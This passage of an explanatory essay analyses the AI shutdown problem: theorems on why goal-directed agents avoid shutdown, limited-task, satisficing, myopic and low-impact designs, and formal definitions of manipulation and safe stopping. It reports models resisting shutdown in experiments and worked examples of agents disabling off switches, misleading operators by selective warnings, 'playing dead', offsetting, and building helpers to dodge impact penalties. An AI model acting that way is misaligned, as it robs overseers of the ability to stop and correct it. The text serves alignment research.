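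3. That machine will in fact escape at once and press the button.
4. People will then stop building stronger machines.

Suppose that, on a single scale of ability, machines can escape the inner sandbox at 5 and become dangerous at 8. If people test a machine at 6, it shuts itself down and they stop. If they go straight from 4 to 9, the valve gives no warning.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and doesn't expect them to reassure anyone. The first requires designers to anticipate every dangerous ability. The third could fail if training had taught the machine to complete every objective it received, because it might then delay the shutdown until it had finished its secondary task. It might also waste time trying to escape, although Conitzer thinks designers could make it give up quickly. It would be worse if the machine worked well for years, until people depended on it, and then found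 a way to switch itself off.

The fourth assumption is about people, and no change to the machine's goal can make it true. A company whose product kept shutting itself down would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and switch the machine back on. Each time the company did this, the next machine would have to be more capable to shut itself down.

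## Whether a limited task removes the incentive to avoid shutdown

A designer who distrusts all of these constructions might try limiting the agent instead, since a machine that only has to paint one batch of cars or answer one question has little left to gain by staying on. Developers could keep its task small, ask only for a decent result, make it short-sighted, or leave it ignorant of its off switch. Whether each limit works depends on whether it takes the agent outside the conditions of Thornley's theorems.

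### A task that can be finished

Suppose an agent cares only about whether it repairs a database. If it keeps running, it will succeed 98% of the time. There is a 5% chance that someone will press the shutdown button first, so if the agent leaves the button alone, its chance of success is 0.95 × 98% = 93.1%. Disabling the button takes some effort, which lowers the chance of success from 98% to 97%, but this is still higher than 93.1%, so an expected utility maximiser disables it.

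This goal has a best possible outcome, but that breaks none of the conditions of the First Theorem. The goal looks more promising against the Second Theorem, which shows that an agent that makes many distinctions will often care about the button. If the agent recognises only two grades of outcome, done and not done, it is indifferent in two of the four possible pairs of one short and one long run. But real agents choose between lotteries, and a chance of success can be anything from 0 to 100%. If the agent distinguishes whole percentage points, there are 101 grades, and it is indifferent in about 1% of pairs.

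Finishing the job doesn't fully remove the incentive to avoid shutdown either. An agent that is 99.9% sure the repair worked can still raise its probability of success by up to 0.1 percentage points by staying on to check.

A bounded goal does limit how much the agent will give up to tamper. In the example, removing the risk of a press is worth 0.05 × 98 = 4.9 points, so the agent would leave the button alone if disabling it lowered the chance of success by more than that. Tampering could never be worth more than 100 points, so an agent with a finishable task can't come across the kind of huge gain that Thornley feared would overcome a trained aversion to tampering. A designer can use this limit to work out how strong the aversion has to be, although the aversion could still be too narrow.

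The calculation assumes that the agent cares about nothing except its task. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this kind of assumption. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Russell imagined a machine that, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. An agent like that might well not interfere with its shutdown button, but the reason would be its other values, not the limits of its task. A model's answer about a hypothetical case is also weak evidence of how it will act partway through a real task.

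The shutdown experiment by Schlatter and colleagues is more direct evidence, because three models resisted although their task was only a short list of maths problems. Thorstad points out that the models had no reason to think the shutdown would do more than interrupt their work. A team at Google DeepMind repeated the test with three leading models and told them exactly how to comply, which was to keep asking for the next problem. The resistance disappeared, so clearer instructions prevented it when the small size of the task had not.

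### Settling for good enough

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan that meets a fixed standard. If the database agent's standard is a 90% chance of success, both of its plans qualify, and nothing makes it choose the safe one.

This agent violates Better Chances, because it prefers success to failure but doesn't prefer a 97% chance of success to a 93.1% chance. It violates the condition only above its threshold, though, so it can still act sensibly and do good work. The First Theorem no longer implies that it will reliably tamper. If two plans are acceptable and only one involves tampering, even a weak aversion to tampering could lead the agent to choose the other.

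The trouble starts when people become more likely to press the button.

| Chance of a press | Success if the agent leaves the button alone | Success if it disables the button | Plans that reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.1% | 97% | Both |
| 8% | 90.2% | 97% | Both |
| 10% | 88.2% | 97% | Only disabling |
| 50% | 49% | 97% | Only disabling |

Once the chance of a press passes about 8.2%, only disabling the button meets the satisficer's standard. People are most likely to press the button when something has gone wrong, so the satisficer disables it when they need it most. A designer could lower the standard, but an agent that leaves the button working at a 50% chance of a press has to accept failing more than half the time.

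Quantilisation is a more careful form of mild optimisation. The designer starts with a distribution of actions that is safe on the whole, such as the things a competent person might do, and the agent picks at random from the best few per cent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. Suppose that people doing the job would disable a safety switch once in 10,000 times. An agent that picks from the best 1% of their actions will do so at most once in 100 times, even if every case of tampering falls within that 1%. If it picks from the best 10%, the limit is once in 1,000, but it will do the job less well. These limits apply to each decision separately. Over 100 independent decisions with a 1% risk each, the chance of tampering at least once is 63%.

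All of this depends on a trustworthy distribution, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where one would come from. Records of people at work, an obvious source, would contain little about how to behave with an off switch, because people don't have one.

Researchers at Google DeepMind do not expect general limits on optimisation to be worth using, because such limits weaken an agent's planning on every part of its task (*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025). The case for mild optimisation is that an agent has to search harder to find a harmful shortcut than to find the intended behaviour. This may be true of elaborate ways to cheat, but blocking an off switch could be one of the first plans a capable agent considers.

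### Short horizons

An impatient agent has less to gain from staying on. With a discount factor of 0.4, the agent from the Third Theorem values 101 facts at the next step as much as 40.4 facts now, so it would give up at most about 40 facts now to avoid being off at that step. That limit falls to about 16 facts if the 101 facts are two steps away, and to about one if they are five steps away.

An agent with any discount factor above zero still has some patience, so the Third Theorem still applies, though the agent will give up less to tamper with its shutdown. Safety then depends on whether tampering always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to, which Thornley calls the key question for impatient agents. It is hard to be confident about the answer when the agent is a program that might block its shutdown by changing one line of code.

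The same numbers show how much less useful the agent becomes. It would rather have 50 facts now than 101 at the next step, and two facts now than 101 five steps from now. Five steps might take a software agent only a few seconds.

A designer could instead set a deadline, so that the agent cares fully about everything it does within an hour and not at all about what comes later. Suppose it finds 10 facts a minute. Halfway through, a shutdown would keep it from finding another 300 facts, so it would give up almost that many to prevent one. With a minute left, it would give up at most 10. A deadline gives the agent no reason to run past the hour, but it does not make the agent stop earlier when someone asks.

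Myopic training tries to keep the agent useful by supplying foresight from outside it. Trainers adjust the agent only in response to what happens within a short horizon, and an overseer approves or disapproves of each action based on where it might lead. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this method kept language-model agents from learning multi-step schemes for cheating. Hudson's one-step rewards work similarly, but with a forecast in place of the overseer. An agent that cared only about its next approval would lack even minimal patience, so the Third Theorem would not apply to it. However, it would plan only as well as its overseer could judge plans, and it might still tamper if the overseer failed to recognise the tampering.

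### Agents that don't know about the switch

The First Theorem covers only agents that believe their actions affect the chance that the shutdown button is pressed. An agent that doesn't represent the button, such as MuZero, can't prefer one way of influencing it to another, so it is safe to switch off even if its preferences meet all of the theorem's conditions. This is why people don't worry that a chess program will resist shutdown in order to win.

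How long an agent stays unaware of its shutdown switch depends on its job. A robot that paints cars in a closed factory may never need to know about its switch, but an agent that repairs databases has to know that programs stop and that administrators stop them. Thornley notes that the leading companies are trying to build agents that understand the wider world and act in it. Anyone who asks such an agent to stop also tells it that stopping is possible. An agent unaware of its switch might also break it by accident, for example by filling the disk space that the shutdown program needs.

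A system that only answers questions combines several of these limits. If it computes for a fixed time, returns the best answer it has found and stops, people have little left to shut down. If it can run for as long as it needs, people might have to interrupt it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment of Marvin Minsky's in which a machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in mathematics, turns the whole planet into computing hardware. Whether the hypothesis is true is a yes-or-no question, but any amount of additional resources might help to answer it.

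Switching off the system also has no effect on answers that people have already used. If it wrote a program to run a power station, the program will keep running. It is also easy to turn a system that only answers questions into one that acts. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) points out that a language model placed inside software that lets it plan towards goals may conclude that the surest way to finish its task is to keep running.

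### Counting the goals that favour staying on

The examples so far assume that the agent's goal is the task people gave it. Training might have given it a different goal, which need not be small. Biyani and colleagues tested shutdown only with tasks stated in a model's instructions, and they expect that models with misaligned goals of their own could resist more. Since nobody can list the goals a system might have, some researchers have tried to work out what share of all possible goals would give it a reason to stay on.

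Turner and colleagues consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. In their main example, the agent starts in a hallway and can go left into one room, go right into another, or shut down for good. It can stay forever in one state on the left, in either of two on the right, or in shutdown. If the agent maximises its average reward over an endless run, shutting down can be best only when shutdown has the highest reward of these four states. When any set of different rewards is assigned to the states in every possible way, this happens in at most a quarter of the assignments.

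The general theorem shows that, for most assignments of rewards, such an agent avoids entering any one final state when it could reach several others. Shutdown is a final state from which the agent can reach no others, so for most assignments the agent avoids it.

The result also holds for agents that don't maximise. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the example of Pac-Man, in which the player can die at once by running into a ghost, or survive and finish with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign values of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximiser survives in four cases and dies in two. A satisficer that accepts anything worth at least 3 survives in two cases, and in the other four it picks at random between the ghost and a fruit. Averaged over all six, both agents survive two-thirds of the time, as would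 an agent that always chose the worst outcome. If an agent's choice depends only on the values of the outcomes, mild optimisation can change which goals lead to shutdown, but not how often shutdown happens across all of them.

Turner and Tadepalli prove a similar result for quantilisers that start from a uniform distribution. A quantiliser is therefore safe only if tampering is already rare in its starting distribution.

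These theorems require an agent to be *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect it from one outcome to another. A machine that always does the same thing, such as a thermostat, is not retargetable, so the theorems don't apply to it. The task-limited AI described on Arbital isn't exempt for this reason, because it is supposed to carry out whatever order comes next. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to produce more retargetable agents. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm never leaves the first room, whatever items its designers reward, while a better explorer can be sent almost anywhere. A safe design would have to take on different tasks while always responding to the off switch in the same way.

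### What patience changes

The shutdown result of Turner and colleagues is about average reward over an endless run, which corresponds to a discount factor approaching 1. At a discount factor of zero, an agent in the hallway considers only the reward of the next state. Because it has three possible moves, shutting down is best in a third of the assignments, compared with a quarter for the patient agent. If the right-hand room had 98 resting places instead of two, shutdown would be best for a patient agent in at most 1% of assignments, but still in a third for the impatient agent. The impatient agent's incentives depend on how many moves it has now, not on how large a world it could eventually reach. Turner and colleagues left the extension to ordinary high discount factors for later work. Their claim that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others is a conjecture.

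Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, give a result for discount factors below 1 that counts only the goals that fit an agent's training. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far end, so reaching the coin and reaching the end both fit its training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

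In Krakovna and Kramar's model, a trained agent enters an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on, and it can't return to any state it saw in training. Its training therefore doesn't constrain the rewards of the states ahead. If a goal makes shutting down best, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state produces a new goal that fits the training equally well. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once, so the new goal makes carrying on better if the expected discounted number of visits to the other state is greater than one. If $n$ states meet this condition, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

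To see how patience enters, imagine a long corridor in which the agent can stop for good at any step or walk on to a new state. A state that it reaches at step $k$ counts if

$$\frac{\gamma^{\,k-1}}{1-\gamma}>1,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

| Discount factor | States that count | Share of goals that avoid shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | At least 50% |
| 0.9 | 22 | At least 96% |
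| 0.99 | 459 | At least 99.8% |

A short horizon weakens the result a good deal, but even at 0.4 at least half of the goals favour staying on.

The length of the task may matter more than the agent's patience. The proof relies on the agent collecting the same reward again at each visit, whereas repairing a database is usually worth something only once. If an agent could collect each reward only once, the discounted number of rewarded visits could never exceed one, and the proof would fail at every discount factor. Both models also give the state of being off a single fixed reward, so an agent that shuts down after finishing its job gets the same reward for being off as one that shuts down before starting. For a task-limited AI, whether the job was finished is most of what matters, since the cars stay pink after the machine is off. These theorems therefore apply better to open-ended goals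 than to finishable ones. They don't show that finishable goals are safe, and the database agent had a reason to disable its button that doesn't depend on them.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. A natural way to keep a task short is to penalize the agent for every step it runs, but this would break the assumption. The agent might then have an incentive to be shut down, like the agents with negative rewards that Martin, Everitt and Hutter described.

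### Whether all these goals are equally likely

Krakovna and Kramar get from a share of goals to a prediction by assuming that training picks one of the compatible goals at random. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that this is implausible. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake has probably never been in that situation before, but will almost certainly not steal it, because they have learned that stealing is wrong. On the random-choice assumption, we couldn't use their experience to predict what they would do, and each extra option, such as killing the snake or frightening children with it, would make them less likely to walk away. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also learn general features, such as what counts as theft, and apply them to new cases.

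Thorstad makes a similar objection to Turner and colleagues in the other paper. Suppose that designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep and from which it can never return. With 100 such states next to the original two rooms, about 97% of the reward assignments would lead a patient agent to enter Dreamland. If the theorem described real agents, designers could solve much of the shutdown problem by adding more harmless states. But a sensible agent would presumably see that all the states in Dreamland are equivalent, and then we can't predict what agents will do from the number of states. Thorstad gives the example of a person deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding more crimes to the options barely raises the chance that a decent person will commit one.

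These objections are convincing against anyone who reads $n/(n+1)$ as the probability that a real system will resist shutdown. Turner and colleagues had already warned that some assignments of rewards may be more likely than others, and that designers try to choose good ones. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice among their simplifying assumptions.

A weaker conclusion still holds, which is that good behaviour in training is compatible with many goals that favour avoiding shutdown. Learning general features doesn't rule this out, because an agent can learn the wrong one, as the CoinRun agent did with the end of the level. Thorstad replies that such examples come from very simple systems, and that broader training leaves less room for these mistakes. That seems right as a trend, but the models that Biyani and colleagues tested had very broad training, and their compliance still varied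 between sets of tasks. Thorstad also accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests, and that including more would make systems safer.

How much the choice of goal matters depends on how different a new situation is from the old ones. Krakovna and Kramar assume a complete break with training, whereas Gunter and colleagues, who include Krakovna, study small changes. If, in one setting, every policy within some margin of the best one shuts down in fewer than $N$ steps on average, then in a sufficiently similar setting, every policy within half that margin shuts down in fewer than $N+1$ steps. The exception is a policy that "plays dead" by entering a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but that it can leave. Designers need to know what reward the agent is pursuing, but the reward only has to make shutting down the best policy, which an impatient reward can do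 without reflecting human values.

For language models, Gunter and colleagues bound how quickly the chance of not shutting down can grow as inputs become less like those in testing. Their definition of safety is looser than Thornley's, since an agent may resist for a while, or influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it eventually stops. With that reservation, their results support using a machine only for jobs that closely resemble those it has been tested on. They give much less assurance about a machine that must accept any order it receives.

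## Whether shutdown, manipulation and low impact can be defined without human values

Limiting an AI to a small task doesn't make it easy to stop, so its designers also have to give it some general rules. It should shut down when told to, avoid manipulating the people who might tell it to, and change little in the world beyond its task. Defining each rule requires some information about human values, but the amount varies a good deal. None of the rules refers to happiness, fairness or anything else people care about, and if designers could define them all in neutral terms, a task-limited design would avoid value loading.

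### Stopping in the middle of a job

Shutdown is easy to define for a program that runs on one computer and has barely affected the outside world. Soares and colleagues suggest that such a program could save its state to disk and turn off the power. Their harder case is an agent that has started constructing a building. If the agent stops controlling its heavy machinery as soon as the shutdown signal arrives, it may endanger people nearby. If it first takes down everything it has built, parts of the agent will have to keep running for hours or days.

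Suppose one of the agent's cranes is holding a two-tonne beam above a street. Halting at once leaves the beam hanging, and lowering it takes ten minutes, during which the agent still controls a crane. An order to leave the site safe before stopping would allow those ten minutes, but an agent that preferred to keep working could also use it as an excuse to finish the roof.

Carey and Everitt (2023) add two more cases in *Human Control*. Switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off one that has passed its work to other agents might achieve nothing. Their formal model therefore separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which has to include any subagents. Ideally, they write, the agent would stop influencing the world and responsibly hand control back to the user. It may be possible to define being off without reference to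 human values, but defining a responsible shutdown requires them, because someone has to decide whether leaving a beam hanging is worse than letting the system run for ten more minutes.

Engineers can make that decision in advance for a particular site. They might write a procedure for lowering any load, applying the brakes and cutting the power within fifteen minutes. They would draw on what they know about injuries and damage, but the agent would need only the procedure. This works if they know what equipment the agent will control. An agent that takes on any job, or acquires equipment of its own, will eventually need a procedure that nobody has written.

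### Telling a warning from manipulation

Manipulation is harder to define because, like honest advice, it changes what a person believes and often what the person then does. Thornley doubted that training would produce a general aversion to manipulation, partly because manipulation has no simple definition.

Suppose an agent is reorganising a clinic's appointment records when its operator decides to shut it down. The agent warns that stopping now will wipe out 400 appointments. This is true, but the agent doesn't mention that the operator could restore them from a backup in ten minutes. The operator lets the agent continue, but would have shut it down if they had known about the backup. At a second clinic with no backup, a good assistant should give the same warning.

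If manipulation means making false statements, the agent didn't manipulate anyone at either clinic. Requiring it to tell the whole truth doesn't help, because any warning short enough to read leaves out nearly everything the agent knows, including the server's temperature. The backup matters, unlike the temperature, because of what the operator wants to protect.

Defining manipulation instead as influence that bypasses a person's reason, as flattery does, would not cover the case of the first operator, who reasoned well from what the agent told them. It would also count a fire alarm as manipulation, because the alarm works partly by startling people.

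A definition based on the intention to change someone's decision has the opposite fault, because it counts the honest warning as manipulation along with the selective one. It could also miss a chatbot that had learned to keep people talking without intending to change their decisions. A better definition of manipulation is trying to get a decision that the person would reject if they knew everything relevant that the agent knows. This gives the right answer for both clinics. But to apply it, the agent has to predict what the operator would choose after hearing about the backup, so it needs to know something about the operator's preferences, at least for this decision.

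Soares and colleagues use a simpler stand-in for manipulation in their theorems, an action that makes a press of the shutdown button less likely and scores worse on the agent's normal goal. They warn that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to make a new subagent stoppable, which would make a press less likely by reassuring its programmers, without manipulating anyone. They also would not rely on a penalty for deception, however designers defined it, because they consider code that searches for loopholes dangerous even if its designers expect it to find none.

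Another approach is to remove the agent's reason to influence the press, so that nobody has to define manipulation. Carey and Everitt analyse a method of this kind called causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent chooses the plan that maximises

$$E[U_N\mid \text{do(no press)}]+E[U_S\mid \text{do(press)}],$$

where "do" means that the agent treats the button as set from outside, regardless of its own actions. It prepares for both cases, so it has a reason to keep its subagents stoppable, unlike the indifferent agent of 2015. However, it has no reason to keep its operator properly informed. It wouldn't lie about the appointments to prevent a shutdown, but it might not mention a fire in the server room either.

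### Measuring change without judging it

Of the three notions, low impact looks the most promising to define without human values, because a machine can measure change. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) contrasts it with value alignment as a route to safety, but calls formalising it "elusive".

An early proposal came from Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They give the AI the utility function

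$$U=u-\mu R,$$

where $u$ is its task, $R$ is a penalty for impact and $\mu$ is the weight of the penalty. They put an upper limit on $u$ but none on $R$, so that no success at the task can make up for an enormous impact. The baseline is a world in which the AI never came on, because a random event blocked the signal that would have started it.

To compare the two worlds, designers choose a huge number of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Let $V_w$ be the values of all these variables in a possible world $w$, and let $X$ be the event that the AI comes on. One version of the penalty is

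$$R=\max_w\left|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid \neg X)\right|,$$

the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. None of the variables has to matter to anyone. With millions or billions of them, an AI should be unable to take over the world without disturbing some.

The penalty counts only effects that the AI can predict. If the AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter who then swings a close election, its impact still counts as low because it couldn't have foreseen the result. But a more capable AI would foresee more. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that an agent able to trace the detailed consequences of its actions may find that every action has a large impact, and so do nothing.

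*Relative reachability* measures impact by what an agent makes impossible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define it as

$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big),$$

where $\mathcal S$ is the set of all states, $s_t$ is the current state, $s'_t$ is the baseline state and $R(x;y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $y$. In the simplest version, $R$ is 1 if it can get there at all and 0 if it can't. Imagine a room with two vases. If the robot breaks one, it can no longer reach the half of the states in which that vase is whole, so the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only a quarter of the states, and the penalty is 0.75.

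### A worked example

*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task, and penalise it for changing how well it could achieve them. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most it could earn on auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ be doing nothing. The agent's reward is

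$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the way. Its three auxiliary goals are to display the vase, polish it and sweep the floor. For simplicity, each route counts as a single action.

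| Action | Task reward | Attainable on the three goals | Penalty before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 5, 4, 1 | 0 |
| Go straight through the vase | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 9/10 = 0.9 |
| Go round the vase | 0.9 | 4.8, 3.9, 1 | 0.3/10 = 0.03 |

If $\lambda$ is 0.67, going through the vase scores about 0.40 and going round it scores 0.88, so the robot goes round. It would break the vase if $\lambda$ were below about 0.115, and it would not move if $\lambda$ were above 30.

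Auxiliary goals need not be chosen with human values in mind, even though those in this example mention the vase. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and in their small grid worlds as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. They argue that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals are correlated, so preserving its ability to achieve arbitrary goals tends to preserve its ability to achieve the one its designers should have given it. The result with random goals is the best evidence for a measure that needs no knowledge of values, although it comes from worlds with only a handful of objects. For worlds that an agent can observe only in part, they suggest using auxiliary goals related to the task.

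### Choosing what to compare with

These penalties compare the world with a baseline, and each obvious baseline has led agents to misbehave. One such baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi would change the world irreversibly, so the agent took the dish off the belt.

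Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted avoids this but leads to *offsetting*. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which removes the reason to undo the rescue but also the reason to undo harm. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door on its way to the shops, letting in wind that will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the whole penalty when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it again. To avoid both mistakes, a penalty would have to treat the intended effects of a task differently from its by-products, which requires the designers to say why they wanted the task done. One proposed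 fix keeps rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, but Lindner and colleagues note that this gives it a new reason to prevent its own shutdown.

Doing nothing is not always safe, either. If an agent driving along a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. A penalty that compares the agent's actions with that crash won't discourage it from spilling coffee in the car. Designers have to supply a safe default, which requires much the same knowledge as deciding how a machine should shut down.

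The choice of what to penalise also affects whether an agent is deterred from disabling its off switch. Relative reachability penalises only losses. It does not penalise disabling the switch, because the agent can achieve more switched on than off. Turner and colleagues therefore penalise gains as well, and they calculate the penalty over several steps. Suppose the agent has two chances to disable its switch, the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, and the discount factor is 0.9. Disabling the switch now is worth 10 on that goal. Waiting is worth 9, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step, so the penalty for disabling it now is only 1. If the comparison instead assumes that the agent does nothing afterwards, waiting leads to shutdown and the penalty is 10.

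The table shows which agents avoided the side effect in each of their five tests.

| Agent | Pushing a crate into a corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off switch | Putting the vase back on the belt | Stopping a pallet already in motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, full version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
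| The same, penalising only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same, compared with never acting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same, compared with the start | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

So an impact penalty can protect an off switch without anyone describing the switch to the agent. In the terms of Thornley's First Theorem, the penalty makes the agent prefer not to have tampered with the switch. But this protection is easy to lose. The penalty in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also uses the stepwise baseline but counts only negative changes, as most people would want a measure of harm to do. By the reasoning of Turner and colleagues, such a penalty gives an agent no reason to leave its switch alone.

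### Acting through a helper

An agent can also avoid the penalty by building another agent to do the work. Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent itself could achieve, so it may not account for a helper that the agent doesn't control.

Suppose a robot is penalized for becoming better or worse at reaching a red button. The robot builds a helper and programs it to stay out of the way if the robot heads for the button, and otherwise to do whatever best serves the robot's task. Building the helper doesn't change the robot's ability to reach the button, so the robot incurs no penalty. From then on, the robot does nothing. Under the stepwise baseline, doing nothing never incurs a penalty, however much the helper changes the world.

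The obvious fix is to count the helper's abilities as the robot's own, but the designer must then define "helper". A boulder that the robot pushes down a hill also carries out the robot's plan, yet it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it tried. Penalizing the robot whenever any agent becomes more capable would give it a reason to hold people back too. Relative reachability is less vulnerable when the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted, because the robot must preserve its own ability to reach many states, and a helper that ruins those states reduces that ability.

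### Large harmless changes and small harmful ones

Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and incurs a penalty for each tonne of waste it releases. Suppose one process releases 100 tonnes of oxygen and another releases one tonne of poison, and both earn 50 from production. With a penalty of 0.1 per tonne, the oxygen process scores 40 and the poisonous one scores 49.9. Raising the penalty widens the gap, and above 50 per tonne the AI closes the plant, so no positive penalty makes it choose the oxygen process.

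Measuring impact by lost options instead of tonnes doesn't avoid the problem. Under relative reachability, popping a balloon counts as much as breaking a vase, because each leaves the agent unable to reach half of the states. Killing a cat would count the same if the model records only whether the cat is alive. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states differently and learning the weights from human feedback, which would bring in information about values.

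Attainable utility preservation has a similar fault. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that the method protects the agent's own options. Suppose the only way round the vase is now through a door that locks behind the robot. The vase is unharmed, but the robot can hardly get back to it, so what it could achieve on the three goals falls to 0.3, 0.2 and 1. The penalty for going round is then 0.85, almost as large as for breaking the vase. The robot goes through the vase if $\lambda$ is below about 1.11 and stays where it is if $\lambda$ is higher, so it never takes the harmless route.

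Armstrong and Levinstein fear that if a designer starts with a very large impact penalty and reduces it until the AI does something useful, the AI could go directly from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. They also admit that people want a low negative impact, and that nobody can define the negative impacts in advance. They think it is easier to define the wanted effects and exempt them from the penalty. For example, two AIs could each work out one coordinate for aiming a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each assumes that the other is switched off and the laser will miss, so neither expects to have much impact, but together they deflect the asteroid.

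Recent work mostly asks people for more information instead of looking for a better neutral measure. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines a side effect as a change the user did not authorise, whatever its size. In 201 simulated office tasks, eleven leading models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The risk was highest when the instructions were ambiguous, but even with clear instructions the average rate on tasks containing traps was 8.4%. Authorisation would distinguish the oxygen from the poison if someone had said which was allowed. It needs a list for each job rather than a theory of what is good, but it doesn't settle how to treat changes nobody thought to list.

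Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the attainable utility penalty but replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) uses no formula and tells a language model in plain English that its actions should be "easy to reverse and abort, plainly visible, and comprehensible". A model can follow this instruction because it has already learned a good deal about people from human writing, including what they find comprehensible. What it has learned can also interfere with how it reads the instruction. The paper uses an invented word, "anapartistic", instead of "corrigible" because models associated "corrigible" with ethical reasoning and with balancing the interests of several parties.

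### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt show exactly where human values enter the definition of a machine that people can safely stop. In their model, the agent acts, a person decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent then decides whether to comply. The person's utility is $U$, with zero as the neutral level. A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

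- *Obedience.* If the person requests shutdown, the agent and all its subagents shut down.
- *Vigilance.* The person requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, carrying on has a lower expected $U$ than shutting down. The agent must not undermine this, for example by deceiving them.
- *Caution.* The expected value of $U$ if the agent shuts down is at least zero.

Such an agent does the person no harm on average. Whatever the person observes, either carrying on is at least as good as shutting down, or the person requests shutdown and the agent complies. The result is therefore at least as good as if the agent always shut down, and always shutting down is worth at least zero by the third condition.

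The guarantee fails without vigilance, as *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* showed with an overseer who approved everything. An agent without caution could make itself indispensable. For example, if it ran a hospital's ventilators and nobody else could, a vigilant person would never switch it off.

The guarantee also allows some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power and still satisfy the guarantee, because the person would be better off letting it continue. Carey and Everitt define their conditions by what the agent does, whereas the 2015 definition of corrigibility depends partly on what it attempts. Their conditions are easier to test because they don't require identifying the agent's intentions.

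Obedience and vigilance also keep people in control if they change their minds. Carey and Everitt compare a chatbot that stops when asked and doesn't manipulate its user with one that manipulates the user into giving the wrong instruction, then does the opposite. Both stop when the user would be better off without them. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, the second chatbot would be worth −1 to them, less than the 0 they would get from shutting it down. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it does at least as well as shutting down under every change in the person's values and behaviour that leaves their vigilance intact.

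### Some knowledge of values or all of it

Carey and Everitt call vigilance and caution "value-laden" because the definitions of both contain $U$, the person's true utility function. The definition of obedience doesn't contain $U$, though the agent still has to understand what shutdown is. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that pursues any task subject to all three conditions, but the designers would have to give it $U$ so that it could check vigilance and caution. If the designers had $U$, they could tell the agent to maximise it instead.

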